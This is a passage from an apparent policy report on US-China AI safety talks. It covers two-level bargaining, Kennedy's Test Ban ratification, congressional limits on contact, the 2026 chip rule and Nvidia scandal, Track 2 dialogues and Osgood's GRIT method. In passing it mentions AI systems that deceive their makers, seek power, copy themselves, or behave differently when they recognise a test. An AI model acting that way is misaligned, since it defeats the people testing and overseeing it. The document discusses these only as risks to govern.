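|---|---|---|
| Warnings about runaway agents | All three accept | All three accept |
| Warnings, plus foreign observers at model tests | All three accept | Commerce ministry and companies accept; security ministry refuses |
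| Warnings, plus a year without new chip controls | Treasury and companies accept; Congress refuses | All three accept |

Washington's win-set contains the first two deals and Beijing's contains the first and the last, so only the plain exchange of warnings can succeed. The negotiators, the Treasury and the commerce ministry, would accept all three. They might agree to the chip deal, and Congress might then pass new controls a few months later. Putnam called it involuntary defection when a negotiator breaks his word because he cannot secure support at home. The other side may be unable to tell this from bad faith.

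Win-sets can also change. Suppose a spying scandal made Congress reject even the exchange of warnings. No deal would then be possible unless the Treasury regained Congress's support by promising to show a committee every message it sent. Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator, because he can truthfully say that Congress will accept nothing more. But if he says it too often, his counterpart may conclude that no agreement with him is worth the trouble.

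### How Kennedy won the Senate's consent

John F. Kennedy had to win over his military and the Senate for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He prepared Moscow with public gestures in June, and American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text on 25 July. Kennedy then needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

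Kennedy explained the treaty on television the next evening, before opponents could define it. When Secretary of State Dean Rusk flew to Moscow to sign it on 5 August, six senators went with him, including the Republicans George Aiken and Leverett Saltonstall. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, helped organize a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty.

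The most serious resistance came from people with expert standing. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, testified against the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the country would lose its edge in weapons. The Chiefs gave their support on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests, which the treaty still allowed;
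- continued support for the weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly if the Soviet Union did so;
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Kennedy accepted them. On 10 September he put his assurances in a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, and the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, came out in favour of the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than Kennedy needed.

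The safeguards addressed the objections by giving senators who feared Soviet cheating an assurance that the United States would be ready for it, and the weapons laboratories an assurance that their work would continue. But they also had a lasting drawback, because the promise of vigorous underground testing made a complete ban harder to reach. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after the treaty.

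Trump does not need the Senate's consent to hold talks or open a phone line. That makes the AI dialogue quicker to start than a treaty, but it also means no senator has gone on record in its favour.

### How Congress closed a channel in 2011

Congress can also stop contact with China through the budget. In April 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's funding, added a clause to a large spending bill. The clause barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their money to work bilaterally with China "in any way" unless a law specifically authorized it. Wolf cited espionage and China's human rights record. President Barack Obama could not reject the clause without vetoing the whole bill.

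The science office's director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in Washington the following month anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not forbid the president's diplomacy in this way. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings.

Congress has renewed versions of the restriction ever since. Later versions allow contact if the agency certifies in advance that the contact carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials implicated in human rights abuses. Officials have sometimes been more cautious than the law requires. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference, even though the restriction did not cover multilateral meetings. NASA later reversed the decision. Some useful contact has continued,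 such as a 2021 exchange of orbital data between NASA and China to reduce the risk of their spacecraft colliding at Mars.

A similar clause could bar the Treasury or the Commerce Department from spending money on the AI dialogue. The Mars exchange suggests that cooperation might survive such a clause if it has a narrow safety purpose and shares data that would be of little use to a competitor. An incident channel could meet that description more easily than a broad joint research programme.

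### Washington after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the next morning, with some races still open, they had at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*. Voters named prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as their main concerns, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI talks. But from January Democrats will be able to investigate the administration, block nominees and demand concessions on major legislation, as Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* noted.

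Many House Democrats want the talks to continue. On 18 September, 29 of them, led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio in support of a sustained dialogue. They sought shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and would normally become its chairman. Two days after the election, Representative James Walkinshaw said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). This is probably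 the best argument for a sceptical audience, because it relies on China's self-interest and does not require trusting Beijing.

Democrats are also likely to press for tighter chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that they were strongly signalling this. One pending bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and CNA reports that Beijing would probably treat that as crossing a red line. The new majority therefore resembles the Congress in the invented example, which accepts warnings but refuses to trade away chip controls.

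Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wants more than either government is offering. He asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American laboratories in slowing development until safeguards catch up. None replied by his 22 September deadline, and he then called for a binding, enforceable treaty, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*. A supporter of talks with these goals could easily judge a modest result a failure.

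His committee may not be renewed in any case. The House created it as a temporary panel in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65. On 9 November its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the next Congress to renew it, according to VOA's *Moolenaar urges next Congress to continue bipartisan China committee* (2026).

### The chip rule and the Nvidia affair

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November covers rented computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip capacity. That is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule also requires licences for shipments of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,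 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Commerce said so in its announcement, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took that disclosure as a sign of a split within the government. The law firm also questioned the rule's legal basis, because Commerce had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing services.

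Bessent therefore leads both the AI talks and the department that helped write the latest chip restriction. That helps him with American critics who suspect he will trade chips for a dialogue. But it is a problem for Chinese officials, because the man asking them to cooperate on safety is also working to limit China's computing power. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and threatened countermeasures.

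The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed. American intelligence suspects her of spying for China, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The allegation is unproven. Beijing denies it, and the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, as Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* reported. Investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed broke export law. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips illegally into China.

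The day after the resignation, Bessent complained on television that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed for months, although the Treasury, State and Defense departments wanted them. Trump said that one of the two men wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He added that Lutnick might have held back to avoid one.

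Members of both parties have demanded records or testimony, and Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. After Jensen Huang and Nvidia's general counsel testified, Moolenaar accused the company of "a pattern of disregard for national security", as quoted in Republic World's *Nvidia Showed 'Disregard' for National Security, Endangered US AI Lead*.

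All of this makes every contact with China easier to attack, even though none of it concerns AI safety directly. It also confuses Beijing. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal, because Chinese officials see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". In Putnam's terms, Chinese officials can no longer estimate the American win-set.

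### The laboratories and their employees

AI companies and their staff have made the danger harder for politicians to ignore. In September researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI without guardrails could endanger humanity, and the House Democrats cited the warning in their letter a week later. Amodei proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies.

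This support is of limited use to an official who wants talks with Beijing. Coordination among democracies leaves China out, and Anthropic's insistence on American leadership strengthens Chinese suspicions that the United States wants to contain China. Employees who describe what they have seen inside a laboratory are probably more useful witnesses than executives, who can expect to be asked whether a rule would hurt their competitors. Companies will also have to supply the facts for any warning to China, so an incident channel will not work if they see it as a threat to their secrets.

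### What outsiders know about Beijing

Several Chinese bodies have a stake in the talks, and they probably don't all want the same thing from Washington. The commerce ministry announces the talks and responds to American chip rules, while the foreign ministry led the earlier talks in Geneva. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI at home, and the Ministry of State Security conducts both espionage and counterintelligence.

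Chen's article is the best public evidence of how the security ministry thinks. He put political threats first, including deepfakes and propaganda by "hostile forces", and called for tighter party control over AI. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The article treats AI mainly as a weapon for China's enemies, while the American debate has focused on AI systems escaping control.

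Readers have drawn different conclusions from it. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that it matched private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. Kyle Chan also sees more concern in Beijing, and notes that Xi mentioned loss of control in a prominent speech in July. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security accepts that the party would dislike an AI it could not control, but thinks it is "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution. His caution seems right, because a security service can fear AI and still oppose talking to Americans about it.

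There is very little evidence of a dispute among the ministries. It consists of one minister's article, official statements and the inferences of foreign analysts. No public source describes an argument over the talks or explains who settled it. American planners can reasonably assume that the security ministry could block any exchange of internal data, but they should treat this as a guess and test it with small requests.

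### Choices before the next round

The first people to brief are those who could stop the talks. In Congress, they include the incoming leaders of the foreign affairs committees and of the appropriations subcommittees that fund the Treasury and Commerce departments, because a restriction like the Wolf Amendment would start there. Members of both parties should hear about each round of talks before it happens. Within the administration, Bessent should tell Lutnick's department the agenda, if only so that it does not learn about a proposal from Chinese officials. The laboratories should hear early what a warning would contain, since they would have to provide the information.

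The administration could then answer the main objections by promising in writing that negotiators will not discuss chip controls, share model parameters or reveal unpatched software flaws, and that they will accept no limit on American development without going to Congress. Like Kennedy's safeguards, the letter could also commit the government to keep funding its own AI testing and intelligence on Chinese systems. Ruling out chip controls would leave negotiators less room to bargain, because chips are what Beijing wants most.

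Beijing will also want an assurance. Washington could promise not to use a Chinese warning as grounds for a new export restriction. Without that promise, a Chinese official who reported an accident would take a large personal risk for the benefit of a rival. Congress would dislike the promise and could pass a restriction anyway, so it should explicitly cover only the executive branch.

Both governments should publish the agenda, the responsible agencies and any commitment in matching words. They should keep incident details confidential but brief the relevant committees in closed sessions. A yearly count of warnings sent and received would help Congress judge whether the channel works in both directions, although Beijing may refuse to publish a figure that makes its companies look careless.

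Support usually weakens before it collapses, and several signs would be visible from outside:

- A spending bill names the dialogue or bars an agency from taking part.
- Cabinet members contradict each other in public about what the talks may cover.
- The laboratories stop sending technical staff to help prepare.
- Chinese accounts of the meetings deal mostly with chips, or the Chinese delegation no longer includes anyone who works on AI.
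- A scheduled round passes without a meeting, a new date or an explanation.

Bessent and Lutnick have already quarrelled in public over chips, though not over the dialogue itself. The unconfirmed round of talks on 27 November may be another sign of division. American officials could remove the doubt by announcing whether the meeting took place.

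## Opening private exploratory contacts

China cut off military contacts with the United States in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, had to find out on what terms Beijing would resume them. According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), her side first used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how senior the officials should be and what they should discuss, then negotiated over those ideas in official channels. The two countries agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restore the contacts.

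A government can drop an idea raised by a professor without anyone noticing, but a formal proposal risks a formal refusal. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official who takes part in Track 2 talks on AI, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" about the results of such meetings. Through private contact, each side also learns what the other means by terms such as "loss of control" and which subjects it will not discuss. Each may also find out who can get a message to Xi or Trump, which is hard to tell from an organization chart.

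The Geneva round of May 2024 shows what happens without this preparation, though two Americans explain its failure differently. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, called the meeting "shambolic" in the conversation with Edelman and blamed poor groundwork, because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side chose not to take AI risk seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. Private talks beforehand would have helped in either case, since they could have aligned the two agendas if Hass is right, or shown Washington that Beijing was not interested yet if Center is.

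### Envoy, Track 1.5 or Track 2

An envoy speaks for a leader and can bring back the other leader's answer within days. Governments use one when only the leaders can decide, or when their own officials might obstruct the approach. However, the other side may treat a careless remark as a promise. An American envoy also needs clear authorization, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, but critics of a private mission would bring it up.

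Track 1.5 suits technical questions that officials need to hear discussed in detail. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gave examples at an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Specialists could compare how they evaluate loss-of-control risks, how they test models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and how they build sandboxes that reliably contain a model. Engineers would need to explain these methods, and officials would need to be there to judge which details were safe to share.

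Track 2 talks work best where neither government has a settled position. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the Lima principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, with Track 2 talks first working out which systems those are. The Shenzhen understanding on military operations needs similar work because it has no agreed text. Scholars could draft a sentence and compare the Chinese and English versions before any minister had to accept or reject it.

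### Setting up the talks

Each delegation needs people who understand how AI systems fail and people whose calls an official will return, and these are seldom the same people. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, but most of the established unofficial talks grew out of foreign and security policy. A Chinese participant with good contacts in the foreign ministry may have none on He's staff, so a delegation should include at least one person who knows the economic officials.

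Samm Sacks, who joined several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that participants speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. But a meeting that looks hidden is easy to attack later, especially while Congress is investigating Nvidia's links to an alleged Chinese spy. It is usually safer to acknowledge the talks and keep their contents private. The organizers should agree in advance on what they will say if the contents leak. American participants should get legal advice on export rules, which can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export.

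A good first agenda asks no one for concessions. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the longest-running on AI, developed several ways to do this, which its members described in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

- Before the early rounds, each team sent the other written memos on how it thought AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained why these mattered. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers, both have a reason to cut corners on safety and rush ahead. The memos gave each team evidence that the other did understand.
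- The teams worked through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At meetings in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.
- A working group compared definitions. Dong Ting, one of its Chinese members, said that discussing "meaningful human control" was useful even without a common definition, because it showed why the two sides understood the phrase differently.

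Organizers can also ask participants to score possible topics separately before they meet. In a similar poll by ChinaTalk, former official negotiators and Track 2 participants rated twelve topics, partly on how likely official talks were to make progress on them. If both delegations did this and exchanged scores, they would quickly see where to begin.

After the talks, someone has to brief the governments. Edelman noted that officials rely on outsiders to do the thinking because they do not have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. The briefing should therefore be short. One page is enough to set out an idea, who on the other side supported it, what the other side refused and what question they want answered. The two delegations should compare their pages before they leave, since otherwise Washington and Beijing may receive different accounts of the same conversation. One official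 on each side should receive the page and send back a reaction, even if it is a no.

### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first of the Pugwash conferences. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, because a country facing them would build more missiles to get through. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the same argument in June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put it to him at Glassboro, New Jersey.

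American scientists kept making the case at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group led by Paul Doty of Harvard. In mid-1968 Moscow agreed to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit, arguing that well-placed Soviet participants, such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, carried the American reasoning to people in power. This is plausible, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. The defences they were building around Moscow were expensive and technically weak. In September 1967 the United States announced its own missile defence, which Soviet leaders could try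 to bargain away. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in a secret weapons laboratory and took no part in Pugwash, had already urged the leadership that July to accept the American proposal. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders understand the argument sooner, but nobody can show that the treaty depended on them.

Evangelista also observed that the centralized Soviet system made leaders hard to reach, but that a leader, once persuaded, could change policy quickly. China's system is similar in this respect. A Track 2 group may therefore meet for years without visible effect and then greatly influence policy, and it needs members who can reach the very few people who make the decisions.

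### Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing

American and Chinese ambassadors held 136 meetings between 1955 and 1970, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw, and achieved little. President Richard Nixon wanted to deal with China's leaders directly. In October 1970 he asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell Beijing he was willing to send an envoy. The two governments exchanged messages through Pakistan, and in April 1971 Premier Zhou Enlai offered to receive an American envoy.

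Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the trip. During a visit to Pakistan he pretended to be ill, flew to Beijing and talked with Zhou for about 17 hours between 9 and 11 July. On 15 July Nixon announced that he would visit China. He went in February 1972, and the two governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué, in which each set out its own position on Taiwan.

The effect of this contact is far better documented than that of Pugwash, because the US government released its transcripts of the talks about three decades later. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and Zhou had barely touched on Taiwan, but the transcripts show that they discussed it at length. Kissinger told Zhou that the United States would not support Taiwanese independence and would withdraw some of its troops from the island.

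Secrecy protected the trip from opponents in both countries, but it also caused problems. Nixon kept his own secretary of state, William Rogers, out of the preparations. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, learned of the new policy only minutes before the public did, and many Japanese lost confidence in American promises. A secret AI mission would also keep companies and regulators uninformed, though an agreement on AI would need their help. Kissinger did not have this problem because he was sounding out an entirely new relationship, which two leaders could create by themselves.

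### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes. The exchanges had both governments' approval and were closer to Track 1.5 than to a scholars' meeting. The scientists worked on ways to verify arms control and to guard and account for nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for this work at an institute near Beijing.

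By then a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, was starting to investigate how American technology reached China. In its report, released in redacted form on 25 May 1999, the committee accused China of stealing design information on seven American nuclear warheads. It listed scientific contacts among China's methods, and the exchanges stopped.

Some of the charges were better supported than others. That April, American intelligence agencies had concluded that China obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this probably sped up its programme, though they could not say by how much. Later that year, scholars at Stanford found serious errors in the Cox Report. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist who came under suspicion, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data, and prosecutors never showed that he had passed anything to China.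 Much of the alleged theft also predated the exchanges.

The exchanges between the institutes probably made later cooperation on nuclear material security easier. The two countries took up the subject again in the 2000s and opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016, although both governments also had new reasons to worry about nuclear terrorism after 2001. There is no good evidence that the exchanges changed China's policy on its own weapons.

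Participants in AI talks should expect the same kind of scrutiny. An American laboratory scientist who met Chinese colleagues in 2025 may have to explain the meeting to a congressional committee in 2027. The best protection would be a written agreement, made with security officials beforehand, on what each person was allowed to discuss.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The idea for an American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security arose at a conference at Tsinghua University in July 2019. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the university's security centre, and the first round took place that October. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, as the funders and reports that the teams met in neutral countries. The teams published nothing about the dialogue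 for the first few years. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, later led the American delegation.

The teams have kept up their pace of meetings under Trump. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025 and held their 14th in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026), more than 40 people attended. They discussed the terminology of "loss of control", how to sort AI risks by severity, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear and biological security. In mid-2026 Edelman and Xiao Qian together described the dialogue publicly at a UN conference in Geneva.

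Its main written products are definitions. The two teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and Xiao and colleagues count three reports on terminology by June 2026. This work is slow, but Xiao Qian pointed out in 2025 that the five recognized nuclear powers took about ten years to produce their glossary of nuclear terms.

### The scientists' statements and the Geneva meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together eminent scientists, mostly from China and the West. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and dean at Tsinghua, among the signatories of the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, signed the second and third.

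Each statement was more specific than the one before about what governments should require. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists called for global action, including the registration of powerful models. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including a ban on systems that could copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their makers. In Venice that September, they turned to enforcement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines, and countries could deny market access to those that failed. The scientists also wanted plans for reporting and responding to incidents. The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 dealt with keeping advanced systems under human control. As of March 2026, it was the latest dialogue listed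 in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

In the third set of contacts, staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times made the meetings public in January 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarized its report. Governments knew about the meetings. Firstpost (2024) adds that the Chinese side included Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The large Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to DailyAI's summary of the Financial Times report, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The Western developers were therefore talking mainly to Chinese researchers. The participants have not published any joint text, and outsiders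 cannot tell whether the meetings continued in 2025 or 2026.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations also runs a less-known dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its eighth meeting, in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, overlapped with the Trump-Xi summit in Busan. Former officials and people from industry discussed semiconductors and AI off the record, then recorded their recommendations in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Economic officials now run the AI talks, so this group may be better placed than the security experts to reach those officials.

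### Did any of this reach an official text?

Participants most often cite the Lima statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl said the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle before Biden and Xi endorsed it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, went further and told KPBS that years of quiet Track 2 dialogue had made the agreement possible.

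Kahl's claim is easier to accept than Shanahan's. Washington had adopted the principle two years earlier and was publicly pressing China to match it, so it did not need scholars to suggest the idea. The Track 2 talks may have helped Beijing see the proposal as harmless, or given Chinese experts arguments to defend it. But the evidence comes from participants, who have reason to think well of their work. Sun, who works at the Tsinghua centre, credits the two presidents with the consensus and describes Track 2 only as a supplement to official talks.

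A more recent overlap between Track 2 and the official talks has received less attention. The Munich round in February 2026 dealt with defining loss of control and sorting risks by severity. In October, people on the Chinese negotiating side said through the Yuyuan Tantian account that almost the same subjects were a priority for the November talks. Chinese officials may have taken the idea from Tsinghua's experts or asked the experts to try it out on the Americans, or both groups may have drawn on China's domestic AI safety framework. Any of these would be a reason to take the Munich discussions seriously, but only the first would show that Track 2 influenced policy.

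The incident channel the governments announced in September 2026 resembles the reporting plans in the Venice statement, but many people had proposed something similar by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the statement influenced the governments. The scientists' dialogues may have had more effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment traces the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, partly to senior Chinese AI figures who had taken part in international forums such as the Bletchley summit.

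Beran's use of Track 2 to restart the military talks is better evidence than any of the AI cases, because she was the responsible official and has described how her side raised its ideas informally there and then negotiated on them officially. No official has publicly given a comparable account for AI.

### How private contacts fail

The most common failure is that no participant can reach a decision-maker. Such meetings can be friendly and intelligent, and may go on for years before anyone notices the problem. One sign is that participants return to each meeting without a reaction from their own government. Organizers can check by giving the other side a small question that only an official could answer. At present, a good one would be whether the round planned for 27 November took place and, if not, when it will. An answer that later events confirm would show that the other side can reach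 officials, but if no answer comes, the organizers need different people.

Leaks harm individuals most. When the Geneva meetings became public in 2024, the governments already knew about them, which limited the embarrassment. A Chinese engineer whose name appeared next to a frank remark about a laboratory's mistakes would be in a worse position. Xiao writes that researchers need to meet without fearing that it will make later travel or academic exchanges harder, and she recommends meeting on virtual platforms or in third countries. It is a sign of trouble when participants start reading from prepared statements, send junior substitutes or ask for their names to be taken off the list. The organizers should then make the group smaller and stop circulating notes until they know what went wrong.

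Talks can also become a substitute for action. A government under pressure to do something about AI can point to a dialogue it supports, and the participants can justify continuing by producing another glossary. It is hard to tell when this has happened because good dialogues also have unproductive periods. Hass said that the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings advanced in jumps, after rounds that seemed to make no progress. A group has probably stopped being useful if it keeps issuing statements on the same subject while no official in either country is considering any of its proposals. Funders could require the group to report each year on one proposal it has put to an official and the answer it received.

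Americans sometimes wrongly treat Chinese participants as independent scholars. Tsinghua is a state university, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a government institution. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the academy, called at Davos in January 2026 for official AI talks to resume. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which reported his remarks, warns that such views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate inside China.

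Chinese experts seem to speak more freely on some subjects than on others. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar, said that he did not expect current methods to lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao Qian said that experts in China argued fiercely about this. Answers about military AI were more uniform. Asked about an arms race, Lu described China as restrained, and none of his Chinese colleagues disagreed. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI, while she was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. An American should therefore treat a Chinese participant's technical opinions as personal, but assume that statements on military policy stay within official limits. If a participant's answers change on the same day as the foreign ministry's, they may be repeating the official position.

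A close connection to the government can still be valuable. Fu Ying's career in the foreign ministry was a good reason to approach her in 2019. But it is a mistake to tell Congress that her successors' statements show what independent Chinese scientists think. Chinese officials can make the opposite mistake by assuming that Americans like Kahl speak for the government. Kahl sounds official, but he has had no power to commit the Pentagon since he left it.

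### When to move to official talks

Hass wants both governments to align their agendas and expectations before their officials meet. Private contacts have achieved this when several conditions held.

- Each government has put one official in charge of the subject and given that person time to work on it.
- The two sides have exchanged short written agendas that match, including the subjects they will leave out.
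- At least one private message has produced an answer that the government later confirmed by what it did.
- Each side can explain in public why it is meeting, in words that the other would not have to contradict.

The official AI dialogue started before all the groundwork was in place. Bessent and He Lifeng are in charge, and both governments can explain the talks in nearly the same words, but their published agendas overlap on little besides incidents. Kyle Chan said at the October event that the official dialogue matters because it amounts to a "green light from the top" for Chinese participants. Experts and companies that avoided the subject in 2023 now have some political cover to discuss it, so this is a good time to bring Chinese developers into private meetings.

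Washington can use that opening before the next official round. It could ask two or three people who know He's staff to find out what happened to the November meeting and which single subject Beijing would most like to settle. If they get a clear answer, Bessent can formally propose that subject. If Chinese officials will not discuss even a date in private, another public proposal is unlikely to do better.

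## Making low-cost gestures and reading the reply

A Chinese official who says in private that Beijing wants fewer AI accidents may mean it, or he may hope that the Americans will relax, and he would use the same words either way. A reciprocal gesture, such as publishing an account of an accident, gives the other government an action to judge.

### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. In his view the arms race was a spiral in which each side's threats provoked the other's, and a series of friendly steps could turn it the other way. His main rules were these:

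1. Announce each step before taking it, and present it as part of a wider effort to reduce tension. The rival may otherwise miss it or put it down to some other motive.
2. Carry out the step on time, whether or not the rival has answered. A government that waits for a reply is already bargaining.
3. Invite a reply but do not demand one. Leaders may refuse a demand simply to avoid looking weak.
4. Keep your defences. The country must still be safe if the rival takes advantage of the step, and it should answer any abuse in proportion.
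5. Enlarge the steps if the rival answers them, so that the risk grows only as the evidence does.

Osgood also wanted the steps to differ in kind and to be easy for the rival to check. He expected the rival to suspect a trick at first, so he advised continuing for some time without an answer. He proposed, for example, that the American early-warning system serve both countries, which would have suggested that Washington was not planning to strike first.

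The hard part is deciding how large the first step should be. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that it has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, yet large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. A very safe step may not convince the rival.

### Evidence from games and from four decades of events

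Psychologists tested parts of Osgood's method with games in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or compete. Each player gains most by competing while the other cooperates, but both do badly if both compete. One player was often a program, so the experimenters could control what it announced and whether it followed through. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this research in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1978, organizing it by ten points from Osgood's proposal, and found that it broadly supported Osgood. Players tended to cooperate more with an opponent that announced cooperative moves and then made them.

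The evidence on keeping one's defences is more mixed. In one experiment, the opponent penalised a player's attack and then began making honest promises to cooperate. Players whose penalty had equalled their own attack cooperated more at first than those who had received a different penalty. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent no longer punished players who exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse.

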